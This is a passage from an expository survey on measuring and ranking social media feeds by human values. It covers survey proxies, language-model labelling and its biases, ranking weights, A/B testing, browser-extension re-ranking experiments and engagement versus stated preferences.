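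Operators therefore need to keep checking a proxy against the value it represents. Keeping at least one measurement, such as a regular survey, out of the ranking helps them do this. Content authors then have no reason to optimize for that measurement, and a growing gap between it and the ranking score is an early warning that the proxy may no longer represent the value.

### Comparing the sources of data

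Five kinds of data are available for measuring a value:

| Source | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Clicks, watch time | Every session produces it | Ambiguous and easy to game |
| Item-level survey | "Is this post worth your time?" | Asks directly about one item | Few answers; sensitive to wording |
| User-level survey | "Have you experienced bullying this week?" | Covers experiences that no single post reveals | Hard to connect to particular posts |
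| Paid raters | Judging whether a post is hateful | Can apply a detailed definition | Expensive; raters disagree |
| Language-model labels | Scoring how caring a post is | Cheap enough to label posts in bulk | Systematic errors that are easy to miss |

An item-level survey asks about one post or video. Platforms usually show it to a random sample of users on a random sample of items. This makes the results less skewed towards very active users than behavioural data, in which a small fraction of people often accounts for most of the clicks and comments. A survey can also resolve ambiguities, such as whether someone who likes a photograph of a singer at an awards show likes the singer, the show or the dress.

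However, small changes in the wording of a survey question can affect the answers. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and whether it would make people angry. Several also said that users rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale. YouTube has dealt with this by offering one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones that go up to "absolutely outstanding".

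A user-level survey asks about a person's overall experience, attitudes or life. Meta has regularly asked people on Facebook and Instagram whether they encountered bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. Classifiers can miss such experiences even when they label every post correctly, because whether a message feels like harassment depends on who sent it and what else is happening in the recipient's life. Results also depend on which questions are asked. In 2020 Instagram found that recent product changes had made the bullying users reported less severe but no less common, so a survey that asked only about frequency would have shown no improvement. Broader attitudes, such as satisfaction with life, rarely change enough in an experiment for the platform to detect the difference.

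Raters can apply definitions that run to many pages, but some of the work may harm their mental health, and their judgements depend partly on who they are. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) cites earlier findings that labels vary with the rater's age, gender, ethnicity and politics, and treats disagreement between raters as information to model. News organisations can also ask the people who made the item. Sweden's public broadcaster has its editors rate each story for importance, public service value and how long it will stay relevant.

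### Predicting answers that nobody gave

A ranking score needs a number for every candidate, so many platforms predict the survey answers they do not have:

1. The platform asks a random sample of users about particular posts.
2. It stores each answer with what it knows about the user, the post and how the user behaved.
3. It trains a model to predict the answers from this information.
4. For each new candidate, the model estimates what this user would say if asked.
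5. The estimate enters the ranking score as one more weighted term.

Predicting a user's survey answer is technically the same as predicting a click. YouTube has described using a model that does this, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used item-level surveys.

The predictions are usually poor for any single answer. One platform reported that its models' predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual responses. That means they explain only about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in answers. Some of the rest is probably noise that no model could predict, because the same person might answer differently the next day.

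A weak prediction can still be useful, because ranking chooses among many posts. If predictions and answers both followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.2, the tenth of posts with the highest predictions would receive answers averaging about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. The gain is modest but applies to every feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to its "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

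An average correlation can hide large differences in how well the model works, though. Several platforms said the same model worked better for some users or subjects than for others, and gave cats and politics as an example. The model also learns only from people who answer surveys, so if dissatisfied users ignore them, it will overestimate how much users like the feed. Once the prediction affects ranking, it is open to Goodhart's law like any other proxy, so the platform has to keep collecting survey answers and comparing them with the predicted ones.

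### Alexandria, a library of 78 values

Language models can label posts for values that no platform has ever surveyed. The largest attempt is a browser extension that lets people reorder their X feed by the values they choose. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, built its library as follows:

1. They collected 145 values from six lists. Three were general: Rokeach's survey of values, Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. The other three concerned online platforms: Stray and colleagues' list, a study of Reddit communities and a study of the Chinese network Weibo.
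2. Two researchers independently removed values that were not about the content of a post, that nobody could identify from a single post, or that depended heavily on personal taste. They then settled their differences, which left 111.
3. They rewrote definitions that referred to a particular platform. The Weibo study, for example, defined "caring for others" in terms of posts by tourism organisations. The new version mentions only users who express concern for other people's health and happiness.
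4. They gave each definition to a language model, which scored posts 0 if the value was absent, 1 if it was weakly present and 2 if it was strongly present.
5. They applied these labels to posts from the feeds of 100 people and merged any two values whose labels had a correlation of at least 0.6. This left 78. Fewer than 3% of the posts expressed none of them.

To check the labels, the team chose two values from each list and had five people rate 30 posts for each value. In 81.2% of cases, the model agreed with the rounded average rating on whether a value was present, with agreement ranging from 68.8% to 100% across values. Its mean error on the 0–2 scale was 0.45, ranging from 0.28 for "biological and physiological needs" to 0.75 for "restraint". An individual rater differed from the average of the other four by 0.61.

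The model came closer to the average opinion than a typical person did. This result is useful but fairly modest, because averaging smooths out individual quirks and almost any single rater will be some way from the average. The accuracy figure also depends on how common each value is. If 80% of posts did not express a value, a classifier that labelled every post "absent" would be 80% accurate but useless. The check covered only 12 values.

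The merging step can combine distinct values, because two values can often appear together without being the same, as the team acknowledges. The correlations also come from the model's own labels, so the procedure may merge two values because the model confuses them. Researchers could then mistake the labels' poor discriminant validity for evidence that people need only one of the two values.

The filter in the second step removed "control over your recommender", because control is a feature of a platform, and "diversity of content", because diversity is a property of a whole feed. Both exclusions make sense for a tool that scores posts one at a time. But if an operator used the library as its complete list of values, its ranking score would include neither, and a feed could fill with posts that each score highly for wisdom but all come from the same author. Kolluri and colleagues leave feed-level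 values to future work.

The labels also describe what a post expresses without measuring its effect on the reader. Reading about physiological needs does not meet them, and posts about friendship may leave a lonely person feeling worse. To find out whether ranking a feed by a value promotes that value, researchers would have to measure the feed's effects on people.

### How far to trust a language model's labels

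People often disagree about which values a post expresses. For *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from X for the 19 values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Everyone who rated one post about invisible disabilities thought it expressed concern for equality, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

The average correlation between two people's rankings of the 19 values for the same post was only 0.201. This understates how much people agree, because most values score zero on most posts and a small change can rearrange the whole order. GPT-4o, given no examples, agreed with individuals even less, at 0.165. After training on the 600 posts that people agreed about most, it reached 0.294. A further model that also used each person's answers to 25 calibration questions reached 0.334, which is higher than the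 average correlation between two people.

Some of the disagreement came from the raters' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. Personal calibration helped men and Republicans more than others, which suggests that the shared model represented their views less well. An operator that uses one set of labels for everyone may therefore favor some groups' readings of a post over others'.

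Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested GPT-4o on much of the same data and got a more favourable result. They gave the model two worked examples and measured how far its ratings were from the average rating on a scale of 0 to 6. Its error was 0.95, compared with 1.07 for an individual rater, though it did worse than people on stimulation, hedonism and achievement. So GPT-4o can look better or worse than a human rater depending on the prompt and on whether it is compared with the average rating or with individual ratings.

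They also tested the labels on 141 users. Each saw two versions of their own X feed side by side, one ranked by a value they held strongly and one in X's order, and had to say which contained more of that value. Participants were right in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 100% for preserving nature but 47% for interpersonal conformity, so labels for some values may make no difference users can see.

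Such averages can conceal errors. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compared seven language models with human raters on news comments and found that all of them tended to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that people considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with at least four. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. The model changed only 2.4% of its decisions when it labelled a sample again, so a reliability check would not have exposed the problem.

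This bias matters for a recommender because people say "you" when they answer each other. A feed that used these labels to demote comments would demote ordinary conversation, especially deep in a thread. Toxicity rises with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but falls slightly according to the human labels. Replacing "you" with "they" in a sample of the comments removed two thirds of the difference. Showing the model the comment each reply answered made the false rise larger.

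Overall agreement with people is a poor guide to this kind of error. In one comparison, a version of Haiku agreed with the human raters better than Google's Gemma did, but only Haiku's labels showed the false rise. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends using a sample labelled by people to check errors separately for each class, such as toxic and harmless posts, and then checking how those errors affect the final result. These checks matter especially for languages with less training data. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on Bangla hate speech and found bias and unstable judgements. Larger models were not reliably better, so an operator cannot assume that switching to one will solve the problem.

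These checks are becoming more urgent because Perspective, the Google classifier behind most earlier research on toxic conversations, closes at the end of 2026, and language models are likely to replace it. Yue proposes having the model label every comment and people label a carefully drawn random sample, then using the human labels to correct the model's estimate. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend. This method gives an operator a sound estimate of how toxicity varies across its threads, but it does not correct the labels on individual comments. If the ranking uses those labels, harmless replies mislabeled as toxic will still be ranked lower until the operator fixes the classifier.

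## Changing the ranking and testing the change

A label affects a feed only when the operator uses it to choose or order posts. Stray and colleagues divide this work into seven steps. Their example is a news recommender whose designers want readers to know and understand several political perspectives. The project rests on the assumptions that recommendations currently lack diversity and that more diverse articles would make readers more tolerant. The evidence for both is mixed, so a team could carry out every step well without making readers more tolerant.

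### Seven steps towards a more diverse news feed

1. The designers study possible side effects. They review past attempts to build tolerance by exposing people to other groups' views, including the failures, and try the idea on some of their own readers. The main risk is a backfire, in which people reject the unfamiliar views and become more hostile. If some readers soften while others harden, the average may not move at all, so the team has to look at how individual readers changed.
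2. They build a metric. Raters look at lists of articles and answer a question such as "Does this set of articles include constructive contributions from multiple perspectives?" A model then learns to predict their answers for new lists. It may pick up a shortcut, such as counting any list with a left-wing and a right-wing newspaper as diverse, even when both articles are about the same football match. Raters can expose this by checking a fresh sample of lists that the model rated highly.
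3. They compare product designs. One option is to show related articles from other viewpoints beneath each story. Another is to change the ranking so that such articles appear in the feed itself. A poor choice shows up as a gap between views and reading: people scroll past more articles from the other side but open no more of them.
4. Engineers implement the design. If they change the ranking, the system has to score whole lists, and there are about 10³⁰ ways to fill ten slots in order from 1,000 candidates. They therefore need a shortcut, such as filling one slot at a time. A bad shortcut slows the page down or misses much better lists. Engineers can check for the second problem by searching a very small pool exhaustively and comparing the results.
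5. The team evaluates the change and argues for it. In tests, diversity may rise while clicks, or visits to some publishers, fall. Colleagues who answer for those figures then have to agree that the trade is worthwhile. If they don't, the change never launches, or it launches with a weight so small that hardly any feed looks different.
6. The team sets guardrails, which limit how much later product changes may reduce diversity. Suppose the limit is 1% per change. Twelve launches that each cost 0.9% would all pass, yet together they would remove about 10% of the diversity score. The loss becomes visible only in a comparison with an old baseline.
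7. The team monitors the recommendations and their results. The diversity score can fall because of a bug or a change in the readership. The model can also go out of date, for example when a new party enters politics, so people need to keep judging fresh lists. To find out whether readers are becoming more tolerant, the team can survey affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. If diversity stays high and attitudes do not change, one of the original assumptions may be wrong.

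### Adding a value to the ranking score

For a value that belongs to individual posts, the simplest change is to add a term to the engagement score, the weighted sum of predicted reactions:

ranking score = engagement score + Σ (weight of value *v*) × (the post's label for *v*)

In an invented example with a single value, three posts have labels from 0 to 2 for how constructive they are, and *w* is the weight on that label:

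| Post | Engagement score | Value label | Score at *w* = 0 | Score at *w* = 0.10 | Score at *w* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.45 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 1.15 |
| C | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

With no weight on the label, the order is A, B, C. B passes A when 0.45 + 2*w* is greater than 0.60, which means *w* is above 0.075. C passes A when *w* is above 0.30. C never passes B with a positive weight, because B is ahead on both engagement and the label. In general, a post with a higher label passes one with a higher engagement score when the weight exceeds the gap in their engagement scores divided by the gap in their labels.

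The order changes only at these thresholds. Raising the weight from 0.10 to 0.25 leaves this feed unchanged, while raising it from 0.07 to 0.08 changes the top post. The thresholds differ between feeds, so the overall effect across millions of feeds is smoother, but a team that inspects only a few could easily misjudge that effect.

In the example, a weight of 0.10 also means that the top post has an engagement score of 0.45 instead of 0.60. If the classifier was wrong and B is not constructive at all, the reader gets a less engaging post with no benefit in return. The weight may also need to change when the engagement model does. If engineers replace that model with one whose scores are twice as high, B needs a weight above 0.15 to pass A, so 0.10 is no longer enough.

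A higher score does not translate directly into more readers. In 2023, Twitter became the first major social media platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The code boosted the scores of paying subscribers' tweets, but their reach could have grown less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the tweet. Only an experiment on the platform could have determined the actual gain.

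### Other ways to change a feed

An operator can also remove posts from eligibility. This is the surest way to keep something out of a feed, but a classifier's mistake then hides a harmless post entirely. The operator can limit the damage by being stricter about posts from accounts the reader does not follow. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted account of X's August 2026 code, counts 26 visibility checks that apply only to such posts. Removal does little for diversity because it cannot add a viewpoint that is missing from the pool.

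Re-ranking suits values that depend on the whole list, such as a variety of authors. X's code keeps the full score of an author's first post but multiplies the second post's score by 0.625, the third's by 0.4375 and so on, down to a minimum multiplier of 0.25. If one author has three posts that each score 0.50, the second drops to about 0.31 and the third to about 0.22, so other authors' posts can rank above them.

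The same approach works for topics or viewpoints. In one simple method, the system fills the feed a slot at a time and picks the post with the highest value of

0.65 × score − 0.35 × similarity to the posts already chosen

Suppose the first post scores 0.60. One candidate for the second slot covers the same story, with a score of 0.55 and a similarity of 1. Another covers a different story, with a score of 0.30 and a similarity of 0. The candidate on the same story gets 0.358 − 0.350, or about 0.01. The one on a different story gets 0.195, so it takes the slot. X also uses a setting of 0.65 to balance score against variety, though its method is more elaborate. After choosing a varied set, X sorts the posts by their earlier scores. Variety therefore affects which posts are chosen, but two similar posts may still appear next to each other.

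If the pool contains too few items that serve the value, the operator can add some. X sometimes lifts one post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the fifteenth slot, which gives it a chance of being read. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one version of the feed contained up to 15% news posts from 95 credible and politically varied sources. Every added post pushes something else down, and participants who received this version rated their experience slightly worse.

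An operator can change the interface without changing the ranking, by adding links to other viewpoints, labels, explanations or settings. These depend on people noticing and using them, and the default often determines the outcome. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document about an option to hide like counts, which 0.72% of users turned on when it was off by default and 35% left on when it was on by default.

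### Choosing the weights

The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, and partly make up for how rare an action is, so they don't directly measure what each action is worth. In X's August code, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a report −234, which led to a widespread but mistaken claim that one report cancels 468 likes. The predicted chance of a report is tiny and would have almost no influence if it had the same weight as a like.

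Weights can also depend on context. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that the August release cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5. But according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code adds 15 to this weight for original posts when the reader and the poster follow each other. A predicted reply to one of these posts therefore counts four times as much as a predicted reply to a stranger's post.

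Companies often want the weights that will keep the most users in the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to find them. Twenty weights with three possible settings each give about 3.5 billion combinations, and a company can run only a limited number of large, long experiments. It could instead check which actions correlate with users returning, but people who write many replies may be keener users who would have returned anyway.

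Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of experiments by using the results so far to estimate how the measurements depend on the weights, then proposing the next combination to try. Someone still has to specify which results are better. Stray and colleagues give the example of a feed in which people view more items but spend less time and report lower satisfaction.

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, used a rare but clearer user action to infer how strongly common actions indicate value. They studied Twitter notifications that recommended posts, and treated value as a hidden yes-or-no property of each notification. Users could tap "see less often" on a notification, and the researchers assumed that nobody would do this to one they valued.

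Suppose, for illustration, that people who click on a notification they do not value then tap "see less often" 2% of the time. If users tap it after 0.7% of all clicks, then 0.7 ÷ 2, or 35%, of the clicked notifications were unwanted and 65% valued. If they tap it after only 0.14% of the clicks that led to a reply, 7% of those notifications were unwanted and 93% valued. A reply is therefore better evidence of value than a click alone.

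The 2% in this example can't be observed directly, because nobody knows which notifications were unwanted. The researchers estimated such rates by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that people valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithm's. They estimated from three days of data that the probability that a user valued a notification was 0.652 after a click, 0.772 after watching a video, 0.932 after a reply and 0.948 after lingering on the post for more than 12 seconds.

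An earlier version of the model put the probability after a click at 0.316, below the 0.5 it assumed before seeing any behaviour. The researchers found that people often click on a notification to see what it is before they tap "see less often". In the invented example, the tapping rate for unwanted notifications might be 2% among people who clicked but 1% overall. Anyone who used the 1% figure would conclude that 70% of clicked notifications were unwanted. The final model avoids this mistake by letting the rate depend on whether the person clicked.

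This method replaces guesses about dozens of actions with a few assumptions that others can inspect, and engineers can repeat it when behaviour changes. But Milli and colleagues tested it mainly by asking whether the results looked sensible, which is fairly weak evidence because they had revised the model when the results didn't look sensible. They did not report whether people were better off when Twitter used it. Not wanting to see less of something is also an easy standard to meet, and a reader may be happy with a misleading post.

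The method also cannot determine how much diversity is worth compared with a reply, because click records don't contain that information. The operator has to decide, consult the people affected or let readers set some of the weights themselves.

### Testing on past data and on users

Engineers usually test a new ranking offline first, by running it on records of past visits. This is quick and puts no user at risk, but the records contain reactions only to what the old ranking showed. If the old ranking showed an article to 1% of visitors and the new one would show it to 10%, engineers can count each recorded reaction ten times. But if the old ranking never showed conservative articles to committed liberals, there are no reactions to count. An offline test is therefore least informative about the readers whose feeds would change most.

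An A/B test gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions, so any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the change. A test that is too small can still mislead. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations in a survey answer, a company needs about 6,300 answers in each group. Cunningham and colleagues report that effects on broad attitudes are typically smaller than this shift. Checking many measurements can also mislead, because out of 20 that the change does not affect, on average one will look significant at the usual 5% level.

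Launch tests typically run for one or two weeks. To measure lasting effects, companies use a holdout, a random group of users who don't get a change for months or years. A holdout can also reveal accumulated losses that a guardrail doesn't detect. However, the operator must keep the old version running, and some people go without an improvement.

X's code includes a different kind of holdout, which can withhold a fixed percentage of post-viewer pairs, though the default is zero. It would hide a few posts from everyone rather than keep some people on the old feed, so it seems better suited to measuring the effect of individual posts than the effect of a ranking on a person over months.

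The workshop that Cunningham and colleagues report on distinguished four levels at which a company can have an objective. The last column applies them to the news example:

| Level | What it guides | Typical measurements | In the news example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal (topline) | The aims of the company or a team | Daily users, revenue, views of rule-breaking posts | Readers who keep returning and understand other views |
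| Holdback | A team's results over 6 to 12 months, compared with a holdout | Changes in views, daily users and quality | Diversity and tolerance compared with the holdout |
| Launch | Whether to release a feature after 1 to 2 weeks | Changes in clicks, views and quality | Diversity and clicks in the A/B test |
| Ranking function | The order of items on each visit | Predicted clicks and predicted quality | The predicted diversity of a list |

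"The company maximises engagement" can therefore mean four things. If managers approve launches only when clicks rise, few changes that increase diversity will get through, even if the company sincerely holds diversity as a goal and includes it in the ranking function. Someone who wants to know what a company optimises should ask about all four levels, and the launch rule may reveal more than the published weights.

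### What short tests and single users cannot show

Stray and colleagues say that users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in a recommender. In a 2018 experiment, Facebook gave some people a feed closer to chronological order. Their time on Facebook had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. In a similar experiment in 2020, time spent was 20% lower on average over three months. The two experiments differed in other ways, so duration alone may not explain the gap, but nobody could have predicted the later figure from the first ten days. Some early losses have turned into gains after a few months, so early results can even have the wrong sign.

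Short tests put some values at a disadvantage. If a more diverse news feed reduces clicks, the drop will probably be visible within days. Any gain in tolerance would have to build up over many articles, and a two-week test would end before it was large enough to detect. The managers can correct for this by launching promising changes provisionally and basing the final decision on the holdout results.

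Even a longer test does not show how creators would respond to a full launch. Suppose a new ranking doubles the views that constructive articles get, and the company tests it on 1% of users. The author of such an article gains only about 1% in total views and has no reason to write differently. After a full launch, the gain would be 100%. Authors might then write more constructively, or they might just add a token paragraph from the other side to score well on the classifier.

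Users also influence one another. If people with the new ranking share calmer articles, their friends in the comparison group will see some of them, so the two groups become more alike and the test understates the effect. Platforms can reduce this problem by assigning whole clusters of connected people to the same version, but this leaves far fewer independent groups to compare, so the experiment must be larger. Ordinary holdout experiments have the same weakness. Several platforms at the workshop had kept some users on chronological feeds for years, but measured only the effects on those users, not on their friends or on creators.

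### Re-ranking feeds from outside the company

Most of these tests require control of the platform. Since the early 2020s, however, researchers have found a way to change the ranking on real social media sites without the company's help. They ask volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that can alter web pages. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, explain how to build one:

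1. When the volunteer opens the feed, the extension intercepts the batch of posts that the platform sends, before the browser displays it. On X, a batch contains about 35 posts.
2. The extension passes the posts to the researchers' server, where a classifier or language model scores them.
3. The server moves posts up or down, removes some or inserts others, and returns the new list.
4. The browser displays the list as if it had come from the platform. The researchers can also insert survey questions between posts.

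Scoring takes time, but volunteers notice the delay mainly on the first load, because the platform fetches later batches in the background. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) used the method with 1,256 people on X. The first load took about three seconds longer than usual, and only 24 participants mentioned a delay. The comparison group had the same wait, so that irritation with a slow page would not cause a difference between the groups.

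Moving posts down is easier than moving them up. X's recommender gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), but the extension receives only those the platform ranked highest. If that ranking favours engagement, researchers who want to promote calm posts have to pick them from the engaging ones. For a wider choice, they can load several batches in advance or bring in posts from elsewhere. In the experiment on X, the researchers took extra posts from other participants' feeds. They moved an average of 85 posts a day down for each person in one group, but added only 11 a day for each person in the other.

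The largest use of the method so far is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Researchers submitted ideas for better ranking algorithms, and expert judges helped choose among them. From September 2024 to February 2025, Stray, Baker and colleagues compared five algorithms with the platforms' own rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people in the final sample. Before seeing the results, they registered ten outcomes and a plan to pool all five algorithms. This made a chance finding less likely and a small effect easier to detect. Both this experiment and the earlier one on X slightly reduced hostility between political camps.

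The extensions worked only in desktop browsers, although people do most of their social media reading on phones. Piccardi and colleagues told their participants to use X on the web, but the Prosocial Ranking Challenge let people keep using their apps, so the platforms' own rankings still determined much of what they saw. Keeping volunteers is also difficult. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension for the challenge, a little over half kept it for a week and answered at least one survey, and there were 3,739 responses to the last survey. Those who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed, but people willing to let researchers read their feeds may not be typical.

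Browser-extension experiments cannot measure how creators would respond to a new ranking, because a few thousand readers scattered across three platforms are too few for any creator to notice. Stray, Baker and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarisation further, partly because creators would adapt and partly because less polarised people share less polarising posts. This is plausible, but their experiment could not test it. Creators who learned to imitate constructive language could have the opposite effect.

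## Usefulness: giving people what they want on reflection

A recommender is useful to viewers if it helps them find things that they are glad, on reflection, to have found. It is useful to creators if it brings their work to people who want it, and to the operator if people keep coming back. Engagement, such as clicks and watch time, is evidence of all three. It is easy to confuse with usefulness, but the two can differ. For example, if one video explains how to fix a dripping tap in two minutes and another takes twenty, the viewer is better off with the first. A system that ranks by watch time will favour the second, and the creator of the better video will lose views.

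Economists call the preferences that people's choices imply *revealed preferences*. A *stated preference* is what people say they want to see. Operators mostly rank items by revealed preferences, and much of the research on usefulness is about what happens when the two differ.

### Why behaviour can mislead

Clicks can reflect habit, impulse or the lack of anything better. The last of these is particularly hard to detect from inside a company, because users can't click on posts the recommender never showed them.

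Some behaviour is better evidence than other behaviour of what people want on reflection. In *Better Feeds*, a guide for platforms and policymakers, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) place signals from users on four scales: impulsive to deliberate, effortless to onerous, inferred to stated, and ambiguous to clear. Sharing a link without opening it is impulsive and effortless, while filling in a long survey is deliberate and onerous. They recommend relying more on deliberate, clear and stated signals. These qualities do not always occur together. A long comment takes effort but may be an angry rant, and a purchase may be an impulse buy.

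Experience at the platforms suggests something similar. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues report on generally found that longer comments, bookmarks and follows were better than quick reactions at predicting whether people would stay.

### A model of impulse and reflection

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model the problem mathematically. They begin with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl may make things worse. In their model the platform, like this host, aims only to make users happy, so any failure comes from misreading behaviour rather than from greed.

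The model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. A visit works as follows:

1. The reflective self estimates whether the visit will be worthwhile and stays away if it will not.
2. While the reflective self is interested, each post is worth *v* to it on average. Each post also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could be doing.
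3. After each post, the reflective self remains interested with probability *q*. Once it loses interest, further posts are worth nothing to it.
4. After each post, the impulsive self wants another with probability *p*, and the user then carries on whatever the reflective self would prefer. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

The part of the session that the user wants lasts 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average. The unwanted part that follows lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) posts, each of which costs *W* and brings nothing. Adding the two parts gives:

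average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Moreishness makes the session longer but reduces the benefit, and the platform can observe only the length. Here are some invented feeds, with *W* set to 1 and the results rounded:

| Feed | *v* | *q* | *p* | Posts per session | Benefit per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
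| Posts stay interesting for longer | 3 | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Posts are more moreish | 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| Posts take longer to deliver less | 1.5 | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Posts are extremely moreish | 3 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the changes lengthen the session from five posts to nine, but only one helps the user. An A/B test that measured session length would give the same result for all three. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging feed is not the best one for the user, its posts must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while being worth less, as the twenty-minute video about the tap does.

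In the last row, the user has quit. As *p* rises from zero to about 0.91, sessions grow to 15 posts and the benefit reaches zero. Beyond that, the reflective self stays away. The operator would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

Moreishness is not always bad. If the value of a post in the starting feed rose steadily from 3 to 4 as *p* went from 0 to 1, the user would do best with a *p* of about 0.55. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising the benefit. An operator therefore needs to know what kind of content it has. It can ask people how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the posts are probably valuable but also moreish. It can also ask how long people had meant to stay. In the third row, they would have wanted to read five posts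 but read nine. Minimising this unwanted use would be a poor goal on its own, because it is also zero when people never open the app.

The argument depends on favoring what people want on reflection over what they choose in the moment. That seems right for someone who scrolls until two in the morning and regrets it. It is less clear for someone who says they want documentaries but happily watches comedies, since people sometimes state the preferences they think they ought to have. The model also assumes that users correctly predict their own lapses. People who underestimate them could keep returning to a feed that leaves them worse off.

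### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied how far Twitter's engagement-based feed departed from users' stated preferences by asking 806 American users about individual tweets between 11 and 27 February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, as a chronological feed for comparison. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. They judged what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side.

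The table gives the differences between the engagement feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD):

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the out-group | −0.17 |
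| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would mean that the average tweet in the engagement feed was angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed. Among political tweets, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 SD. Labels from GPT-4 produced similar results, so the findings probably do not just reflect readers' biases.

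The last two rows are the most relevant to usefulness. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so engagement ranking did reflect what they wanted to some extent. But they liked its political choices less than the political tweets they would have seen in a chronological feed. Internal tests at Twitter had found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the platform. For politics at least, revealed and stated preferences differed.

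The researchers then built a third feed from stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring of roughly 20 tweets. The tweets in this feed were less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement feed.

One possible drawback of giving people what they ask for is that they see more politics they already agree with. In the study, partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The evidence for this drawback is weak, because the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked about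 half of those. A larger pool might have contained civil tweets from opponents that participants would have welcomed. Many tweets also tied because there were only three possible scores. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply without the extra exposure to the reader's own side.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and they had to judge every tweet, although they would normally have scrolled past many. The chronological feed also imperfectly reflects people's deliberate choices, because recommendations influence whom they follow. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on X in which people with the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists and kept following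 them after switching to the chronological feed.

X has replaced its ranking system since the audit, so the figures describe a feed that no longer exists. A later audit suggests that the general pattern lasted at least until late 2024. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 X accounts from 5 to 28 November 2024. A language model operated each account according to one of 14 personas based on census data and a survey of political types. The model read posts and chose whether to like them, follow the author, open the replies or move on. Across more than 200,000 post views, the algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning content than the chronological one. The algorithmic feed did not significantly amplify left-leaning content overall, and it showed right-leaning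 personas less of that content than the chronological feed did.

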